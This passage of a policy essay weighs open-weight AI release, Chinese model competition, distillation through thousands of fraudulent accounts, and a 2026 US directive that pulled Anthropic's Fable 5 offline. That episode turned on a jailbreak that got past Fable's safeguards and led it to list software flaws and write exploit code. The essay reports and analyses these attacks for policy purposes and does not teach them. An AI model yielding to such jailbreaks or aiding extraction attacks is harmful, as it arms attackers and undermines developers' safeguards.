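Commey warns against treating the gap between release dates as the time a particular group needs to find a substitute, but the gap can still give a rough estimate. An average wait of four months corresponds to a rate of 3 a year, and a wait of seven months to a rate of about 1.7. At those rates, release would add about 0.78 to 0.87 of *q* after one month, 0.47 to 0.65 after three months, and 0.05 to 0.18 after one year. The one-year addition is far smaller than in Commey's baseline.

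These figures apply to anyone who can use the next Chinese open-weight model, including opportunistic attackers. Their rate is close to zero only if nobody publishes a comparable model. As long as Chinese developers keep publishing comparable models, withholding an American one delays these attackers by only months.

The same figures also weaken the claim that withholding hurts defenders more than attackers. Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes independently, but a published model becomes available to everyone on the same day. Sophisticated attackers would need a faster route, such as theft, to gain an advantage, and there is no good public estimate of how often that happens.

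Someone who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which neither a small hospital nor a petty criminal is likely to own. Both can pay a cloud company to run an open-weight model for them, often at a low price. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These estimates exclude the attacker's time and the work needed before and after a break-in.

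AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who already have the best closed models. Even a few months can help them a lot if they use the time well. During Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, approved defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, although finding a vulnerability only helps protect users once someone fixes it.

### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

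A developer can't recall published weights, and AISI says that for a model with dangerous abilities this creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Commey represents the risk as a one-time penalty of 0.38 for open weights with safeguards and 0.52 for those without. Like Commey's other numbers, these are assumptions.

How long a published model stays dangerous probably depends on what it is good at. A model that is good at finding flaws in today's browsers should become less dangerous as programmers fix those flaws, though it would still threaten anyone who never installs updates. People have no comparable way to update their immune systems against a new virus. Publishing a model that is strong at hacking may therefore be easier to justify than publishing one that is strong at biology, even if both are equally far ahead of the available substitutes.

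Supporters of release reply that keeping American weights private does not stop others from making irreversible releases. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that an open-weight model has no "kill switch", but argues that leaving open-weight models to China would increase the danger. Hedlin wants American developers to find safeguards that users can't easily strip out and ways to remove dangerous abilities, then share these methods with China, much as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

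If the research succeeds and Chinese developers adopt its results, future open-weight models could be safer everywhere. Publishing safer American models alone would not achieve this, because criminals could keep using GLM-5.3.

A developer deciding whether to release a model can apply NTIA's marginal-risk test by comparing the model with what people can already download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most thorough checks for any open-weight model that exceeds the best closed models, and warns that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

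By that test, Amazon's Ergo probably added little to what either attackers or defenders could do, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was already about three months ahead of it in general ability. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra, defenders everywhere would gain a great deal, but so would every attacker able to run the model, and OpenAI could not withdraw the weights if attackers made better use of them.

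## Copying by rivals and the 2026 dispute over open-weight policy

Critics object that wide release helps China, the rival its supporters want to beat, because Chinese laboratories can use American models to build competing ones. If American companies pay for the research and Chinese companies copy the results and charge less, a hospital in Manila may still end up with a Chinese model.

A Chinese developer can copy an American model by buying hosted access and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. If the weights are public, the developer can also download them and build on them directly.

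### Distillation of hosted models

In standard distillation, a small model learns from all the probabilities that a larger one gives to the next word. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns one word a 90% chance and another 8%. From the second figure, the small model learns which alternative was plausible. Hosted services usually return only the finished text, so anyone copying their models has to collect many answers.

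In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had tried to copy Claude's capabilities through over 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary busy customers. Keeping Claude's weights private did not prevent this, because the companies needed only Claude's answers, which Anthropic sells.

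Chinese military researchers have also used distillation, training systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 academic papers and patents reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). A later review of more than 300 documents, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated methods, partly to make up for their shortage of chips. Distillation is not illegal, as Reuters noted, but opening thousands of fake accounts breaks the developers' terms of service.

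Analysts disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese developers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks it can bring them to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and says Moonshot developed its own methods for coordinating groups of agents.

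The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November 2026. One unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 that month by building on an existing model a quarter of the size. If the source is right, distillation matters to Z.ai, but the company can make some progress without it.

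### Reuse of published weights

In a documented case of direct reuse, Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted one of Meta's Llama models. The researchers didn't need accounts to use the model, so Meta couldn't stop them by closing accounts. Publishing weights also makes distillation easier, because anyone who runs the model can see its full output probabilities and generate as many answers as their hardware allows.

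American companies now copy Chinese weights too. Anysphere built Cursor's Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Chinese developers have less reason to copy American weights while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trails Kimi K3.1 Pro. They could still learn from the training data that Nvidia publishes with its Nemotron models.

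Copying is therefore a weak objection to publishing a model like Ergo, but a strong one to publishing the weights of a model well ahead of China's best. It also counts against hosted access, though less heavily. To rule out distillation, a developer would have to sell only to vetted customers, and would lose many of the foreign users that supporters of release hope to win. Selling widely and hunting for fraudulent accounts would lose far fewer of them, and the delay at Z.ai suggests that this can partly work. But competitors that learn from an American model's answers can still shorten its lead, which reduces what the United States gains from hosted access.

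### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July, American time. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported the company's claim that it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might limit the use of Chinese models. Officials had considered four ways of doing this in 2025:

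- adding several Chinese developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist
- issuing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using their models
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- writing rules under the department's powers to protect supply chains

Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked all four. Some of those colleagues had since left, and Kimi K3 gave supporters of restrictions a new argument. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, wrote on X that the leading closed developers wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

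On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on theft. He said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between means of access to avoid detection.

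Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, doubted that Moonshot had had time to distil Fable, which had been publicly available only since 1 July, apart from a short period in June before the export-control order took it offline. He told TechCrunch that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Nathan Lambert argued that distillation mattered less as Chinese models approached the frontier and developers relied more on reinforcement learning. If distillation were enough, he said, other developers could easily match K3 by distilling it.

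China's commerce ministry also pointed to the short interval between American and Chinese releases. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), the ministry rejected the accusations as baseless and said that many American companies distil Chinese models, though it named none. The timing is a good reason to doubt that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but it does not rule out help from earlier Claude models, since Moonshot was one of the three companies Anthropic had accused in February.

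Nvidia and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August.

The signatories also argued that open weights let startups and public institutions build on advanced models without paying to train one. They expected open weights to increase competition among model developers, chipmakers and cloud companies, and to reduce the risk of customers being locked in to one supplier. They warned that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models required "targeted legal and commercial frameworks".

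The signatories did not mention China, although the threat to Chinese models had prompted the letter. Most of their arguments, like the Action Plan's practical reasons for open models, apply to Kimi K3 as much as to Nemotron. Those arguments therefore give little reason to think that wide use of *American* open weights makes the country safer.

Amodei set out Anthropic's position on 27 July, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calling those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or hostile states, because such actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

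His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its people. The danger would be the same whether or not that government published the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one trained secretly for China's army. This is a limit of the argument for broad release, because the United States could have the world's most widely used models and still face a rival with a stronger secret one.

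Amodei proposed three policies instead of a ban: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His position was closer to the signatories' than the publicity suggested, since he agreed with them about competition and customers' control and endorsed their wording on how to deal with distillation.

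The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that senior administration officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After protests from Silicon Valley, the officials retreated and turned to making American models more competitive.

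### What each side stood to gain

Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that nearly everyone in the dispute had a business reason for their position.

| Group | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers, such as Nvidia | Against restrictions on open weights | People who run open-weight models need chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic want to rely less on Nvidia |
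| Cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon | Against restrictions on open weights | They can sell computing for models that other companies paid to train |
| Startups that build on other companies' models, such as Replit | Against a ban on Chinese models | Cheaper models that they can adapt |
| Startups that make open-weight models, such as Reflection AI | Against restrictions on open weights | Freedom to publish, though a ban on Chinese models alone would remove competitors |
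| Closed-model developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI signed the letter; Anthropic opposed a ban but wanted other controls | Cheap Chinese models threaten their prices |

OpenAI's signature seems to go against its interest in limiting cheap competition. Forlini suggests the company may fear a government that decides which models anyone can offer. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, shortly after the administration had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

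According to The Decoder, the New York Times found that both OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese competitors on national security grounds. Amodei denied seeking a ban. He acknowledged that one would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic openly supports measures that would hold back Chinese developers without prohibiting their models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that critics also thought Anthropic was badly placed to complain about copying, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

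The companies' interests differ most on chips. Keeping advanced chips out of China costs Nvidia potential sales and slows Anthropic's competitors. Amodei put chip controls first among his proposals, while the letter does not mention them.

Huang became a less convenient spokesman on 12 November, when NVIDIA announced his resignation amid a scandal over his affair with an alleged Chinese spy. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later and quotes his statement to Congress that he had not believed she was a spy. Reuters reported that the revelations had renewed calls for a tougher policy towards China. The description of *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls that month's rule on remote access to chips the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal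 does not affect whether open weights help defenders or win users abroad.

### Comparing the proposed measures

By early December 2026, the government had extended its chip controls and placed some limits on its own use of Chinese models. The other measures were voluntary, unfinished or only proposals.

| Measure | What it could achieve | What it would not change | Status in early December 2026 |
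|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on American use of Chinese models | Less dependence on them at home | Use by foreigners and criminals | Not in force |
| Procurement limits | Safer government systems and more demand for American models | Most private use and all foreign use | Partly in force |
| Disclosure | Customers would know which models companies use | The models themselves | Under discussion in November |
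| Action against distillation | Slower copying | Chinese developers' own research | Company safeguards in use; no sanctions reported |
| Chip controls | Slower training of Chinese models | Models already published | In force |
| Testing of all highly capable models | Earlier warning of dangerous abilities | Chinese releases, unless Beijing takes part | Voluntary, for closed models |
| Legal safe harbor | Regular American open-weight releases | Users' freedom to prefer Chinese models | Proposal |
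| Public funding | More American open-weight models | Rivals' ability to copy them | Existing aid for research computing; wider support proposed |

The security argument is mostly about winning users in other countries, and a U.S. ban on Chinese open-weight models would do little to achieve that. A ministry in Jakarta could keep using Qwen, while American startups would lose some of their cheapest models. The ban might help American developers of open-weight models at first by protecting their home market, but they would still have to compete with Chinese models everywhere else.

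A trade blacklist might not stop Americans from using published weights. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the Entity List. Hugging Face nevertheless ran one of Z.ai's models in July 2026. The list mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company, and downloading its weights from a website supplies it with nothing. Making cloud companies liable for breaches would probably reduce use more, though a company could still run the weights on its own machines.

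Procurement limits fit the danger better, because the government and its contractors have the most to lose from behaviour planted in a model. Cotton (2026), the Republican chair of the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to the commerce secretary on 29 July that the Pentagon already barred its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek. Some other agencies had blocked it internally. Cotton wanted to extend the prohibition to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government. He was especially worried that defence contractors were writing software with Cursor, and argued that a ban would also create demand for American alternatives.

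Such limits work only if officials know what their suppliers use. In September, Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

Disclosure could help with this. Reuters reported in November that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials wanted to discourage reliance on the models without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing, but it was unclear how much support the idea had. Airbnb, one of the companies the plan would cover, said it used only a few Chinese models, all through approved American service providers. A notice that named only Qwen would omit the provider, which matters more to a customer's privacy than the model's nationality. A useful notice would also identify who runs the model and where.

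#### Distillation and chips

Developers can act against distillation without government action. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October. One stops customers from altering the record of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Such safeguards may inconvenience honest programmers, so developers must weigh protection against the wide use they want.

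Fedasiuk advises the government to punish fraud but not distillation itself. He argues that a ban would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. It would also protect two or three large developers and harm everyone else. Sanctions on companies that create thousands of fake accounts would avoid both problems, though officials would have to prove who was behind the accounts. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, in a Brown Political Review article titled *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

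Chip controls can slow a Chinese developer whether or not it copies anyone. After November's rule on overseas data centres took effect, sources told Reuters that Moonshot expected to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it lost all overseas computing. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could be delayed into 2027 for the same reason.

Longer gaps between Chinese releases would give American open-weight models a better chance of catching up and leave foreign users with fewer alternatives to hosted American models. But chip controls make distillation more valuable to Chinese developers, since it lets them do more with the chips they have. Chip controls and limits on distillation would therefore work better together than separately.

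#### Testing

In August the administration completed a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the text states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, thought this might give Chinese developers a "boost". Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, replied in effect that the framework depended on cooperation and was never the right tool for dealing with Kimi K3.

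Amodei's version of testing would be mandatory and cover open-weight models too, but exempt less capable models from startups and universities. It would help most with American open weights, which nobody can withdraw after publication. American officials can also test Chinese models, but they can't stop a company like Moonshot from publishing them. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons because it also has an interest in preventing their spread.

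#### More American open-weight models

Leading developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against threats such as distillation. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by three writers at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed in October that any developer claiming this protection be required to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they had passed independent risk evaluations. The writers think programmers choose Chinese models partly because irregular American releases are hard to plan around.

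The proposal addresses a real weakness, since users value regular new versions. Its effect would depend heavily on how long developers waited before release. Because Kimi is only about three months behind the closed frontier, a developer that waited a year would usually publish a model much weaker than Kimi. A model released after three months would be competitive, but developers might then decide that antitrust protection was not worth the lost sales.

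Public funding would not require that bargain. The July letter's signatories wanted more computing for startups and researchers, along with public investment in shared datasets and testing tools. Cotton and the House committees also called for American alternatives to Chinese models. The government could pay for models that companies have little commercial reason to publish, including the small, cheap ones that account for most downloads.

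## Wide release against government pressure to withhold frontier models

In June 2026, a month before the dispute over Chinese open-weight models, the US government restricted two closed American models that Anthropic offered through hosted access. Nobody was proposing to publish their weights.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to vetted organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at hacking. The White House then drafted an executive order under which developers would voluntarily give the government a 90-day preview of such models. President Trump rejected the draft in May, hours before the planned signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day preview. David Sacks, who had reportedly led the opposition to the first draft, called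 the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models" under the final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

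### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Froman complained in *Myths, Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that Americans lost access too. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

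The letter gave no details of the security concern. The reported reason was that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable pointed out several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
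|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Glasswing partners | Not yet launched |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet launched |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations | A small group of partners |
| 1 July | The public | Approved American organisations, with wider access under discussion | A small group of partners |

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed Mythos's partial return on 26 June by letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he dropped the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and for organisations listed in an annex. He kept the right to change the list "at any time".

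The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

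OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wide release, and OpenAI set the public launch for the following day.

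### The security case for the directive

Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from full access to a model that, by Anthropic's account, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic had also said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. When officials learned that a trusted company had got past the safeguards within days of the launch, they could not know what else the method might unlock. Waiting risked giving attackers a powerful tool, while acting risked needlessly depriving customers of a new model for a few weeks.

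Sacks said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The timing also mattered because only ten days had passed of the 30 that Trump had given federal agencies on 2 June to start strengthening the defences of government systems.

Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. It uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to detect and block risky requests, and it deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. A prompt that gets past the classifiers is therefore likely to unlock only requests within this safety margin. Anthropic said Amazon's technique unlocked nothing beyond it.

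Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Under NTIA's marginal-risk test, the jailbreak therefore added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government has not published evidence against it. The company also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. CEPA, a Washington think tank, concluded that officials had overstated the danger.

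The directive was also oddly designed for a measure against hacking. On paper, an American criminal could have kept using Fable, while some of the researchers best placed to fix it could not. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* suggests that officials may have wanted to block the model for everyone and used export law because it was available. The Pentagon was also feuding with Anthropic. It had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities.

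What officials knew on 12 June could justify a pause of a few days to check Amazon's finding. Keeping Fable offline until July is much harder to justify on the public evidence.

A shared way of judging jailbreaks might have shortened the argument. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much effort they need, and how easily others could find them. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would have scored close to zero on the first measure.

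### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the government now licenses frontier models without admitting it. He argued this in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and again in October in Lawfare, a national security law publication. In his view, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so the early-access programme is voluntary "in name only". People on the right reached the same conclusion earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result in June as involuntary preapproval.

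The administration denies that it licenses models. Officials can point to Trump's disclaimer in the June order and to Sacks's argument that a 30-day preview need not cause delay. A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that in two weeks the department had worked to keep America the global leader in AI "while safeguarding our security". The disclaimer covers only one section of the June order, so Commerce could use its separate export powers ten days later without contradicting the disclaimer.

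It is less clear that those powers reach a hosted model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks Commerce probably relied on a rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can impose such controls immediately by letter, as it had done to stop chip sales to China. But Fable's users never receive its weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software on American servers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also expresses doubt that the regulations fit.

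Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that open-weight models have so far escaped such controls because nobody can contain a model after publication. The government therefore restricted the kind of release over which it already had the most control.

"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of June and July 2026. Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreigners, and OpenAI waited for approval before launching even though it didn't need a licence. It is harder to say whether the system has lasted, because the administration completed its framework for early access in August and refused to publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what outsiders still don't know, including which models the framework covers and whether a developer that takes part may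 share its model with foreign governments.

Few people in this debate oppose all government power to stop a release. Anthropic said in its June statement that officials should be able to block unsafe models under a clear and fair law. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. He worries that a president could otherwise favour political allies, for example by counting one party's national committee as a trusted partner but not the other's.

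Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai were more suspicious of Anthropic's motives. They argued that the mandatory testing it supports would burden start-ups and universities but have little effect on Anthropic, because it already does such testing.

### What foreign customers learned

Supporters of release thought the directive would do the most harm to American exports. Four days after it was issued, a technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American products they believed Washington could disable. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) contrasted this concern with the export programme, which was taking applications from American companies that month. The R Street Institute also argued that the government had shown the world it had a kill switch.

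Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU official responsible for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff another wake-up call for Europe. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, adds that foreign diplomats were already frustrated because Glasswing had at first admitted only American participants.

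These reactions show that the directive damaged trust, but not that customers left. Kerry counts about 135 government-funded projects in 46 countries to build national AI capacity, but many must have started before June. Axios reported that the EU launched an initiative at the start of June to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, so that initiative cannot have been a response to the directive.

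The evidence that Chinese companies gained is also indirect. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Fable became unavailable, and cited the ban as proof that American models were unreliable. Its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Investors evidently expected Z.ai to win customers, though they may have been reacting as much to a strong new model as to the ban. R Street says restrictions redirect users to other options but does not measure how many moved. Low prices, rather than the ban, could explain the July record for Chinese models on OpenRouter.

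The shutdown was a poor test of whether customers would leave. Fable had been on sale for three days, so hardly anyone had built a product on it. A customer who lost it could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or switch to GPT-5.5, both American. According to AI Frontiers, most European work did not need Anthropic's best model. If Washington had switched off a model that foreign hospitals and banks had used for a year, many more of them would probably have looked for a new supplier.

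The directive may still influence future purchases. A ministry planning a ten-year contract has more reason to care about a kill switch than a programmer who needs a model for one afternoon. This effect would take years to appear, and would show up first in the terms buyers demand, such as a right to run the model on their own servers.

The shutdown hurt some users immediately. Three days later, about 100 cybersecurity leaders, including former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, signed a letter asking the government to reverse the ban. They said it had taken the best models away from defenders. Allied governments that had hoped to use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems had no equal substitute.

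### Encryption, GPS and surveillance

Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. Encryption is the best-known case. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies export only products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, but in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days with the computers he had available. American companies had to sell weaker products abroad than at home, while foreign companies sold strong ones and programmers shared strong encryption software online for free.

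The Clinton administration lifted most export controls on encryption in January 2000. But in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many modern browsers and websites into using the old, weak export-grade encryption, so a measure meant to help American intelligence had put Americans at risk.

Supporters of release can fairly conclude from this that controls do little good when substitutes are plentiful, but other parts of the comparison don't hold. Anyone with the published mathematics could write an encryption program, but very few organisations can train a frontier model. An encryption program also runs on its owner's computer, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours because it ran on servers the company controlled. The history of encryption is therefore a better guide to what would happen if Washington tried to restrict weights that were already public. Encryption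 controls also didn't ruin the American software industry, which dominated world markets both before and after 2000.

Other countries feared losing access to GPS, the American satellite navigation service, as they do with hosted models. For years the American military deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, so that a user's position could be wrong by about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this practice in May 2000. Europe still went ahead with its own system, Galileo, partly because its governments did not want to depend on a signal that a foreign military could degrade or switch off. China built BeiDou for similar reasons. Russia's system dates from the Soviet period, so American restrictions can't explain every rival system.

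GPS kept its users, and most phones now combine signals from several systems, usually including GPS. But the United States is no longer the only supplier, so it has lost most of the power it had from being able to refuse the service. That loss took a long time, since Galileo began offering services only in 2016. A country may also need many years to develop its own frontier model, but it can download a Chinese one today.

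The US government's later treatment of GPS is perhaps more useful to supporters of release. In 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal as earlier ones could, so foreign users would no longer have to trust a promise. Publishing a model's weights gives foreign users a similar assurance, which no policy on hosted access can quite match.

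Kerry's third comparison comes from 2013, when he was acting secretary of commerce and Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the PRISM surveillance programme. President Obama assured Americans that the programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. His administration later declassified documents and added safeguards, but Europe's highest court has since twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

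Kerry expects the Fable shutdown to do the same kind of lasting damage. He may be right about governments, but customers have been slower to act on their distrust. More than a decade after Snowden's disclosures, many European companies still rely on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

### Whether adoption needs the best models

Foreign customers can adopt American AI without using the newest American model. Anthropic's business customers mostly use its cheaper models. For summarising records or answering customers' questions, a model that is good, cheap and certain to be available next year may be worth more than a better one. Washington could therefore encourage American companies to publish capable open-weight models below the frontier while restricting hosted access to the few most dangerous models. The June directive makes that combination more attractive, because Washington can't switch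 off a model that foreigners have downloaded.

How long officials could restrict the strongest models without losing customers depends on how far Chinese models lag behind, which is about three months by Raschka's measure. If Washington made foreign customers wait one month for each new American frontier model, the best American model they could buy would still be about two months ahead of the best Chinese one. If they had to wait six months, the best Chinese model would be about three months ahead of any American model available to them, and it would be free to download.

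The arithmetic depends on steady progress on both sides and a constant gap. The gap is wider in hacking, at four to seven months by AISI's estimate, so officials could hold back a dangerous hacking ability for somewhat longer. Tighter chip controls or a decision in Beijing to stop publishing the best Chinese models could also widen the gap, but officials can't count on either.

A fixed threshold would be a problem even if the delays were short. Hacking ability that only Mythos Preview had in April 2026 was available in a Chinese open-weight model by late September. If the NSA kept its threshold at the April level, it would soon be restricting ordinary American models whose Chinese equivalents anyone could download. Biden's diffusion rule avoided this by exempting closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones. The NSA's threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency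 updates it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude from the June episode that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also argues against ever-tighter limits on access. Both arguments are more convincing about the long run than about the first few months after a breakthrough, when a closed model may be far better at hacking than any model that is free to download.

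Some customers do need the best model. AI Frontiers makes an exception for some cyber defence, where defenders need tools as good as the attacker's. These customers are few and easy to identify, so a government could approve them individually without releasing the model to everyone. Allied governments' security agencies are the most obvious candidates, but the directive cut off their access along with everyone else's.

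### Models that stay inside the developer

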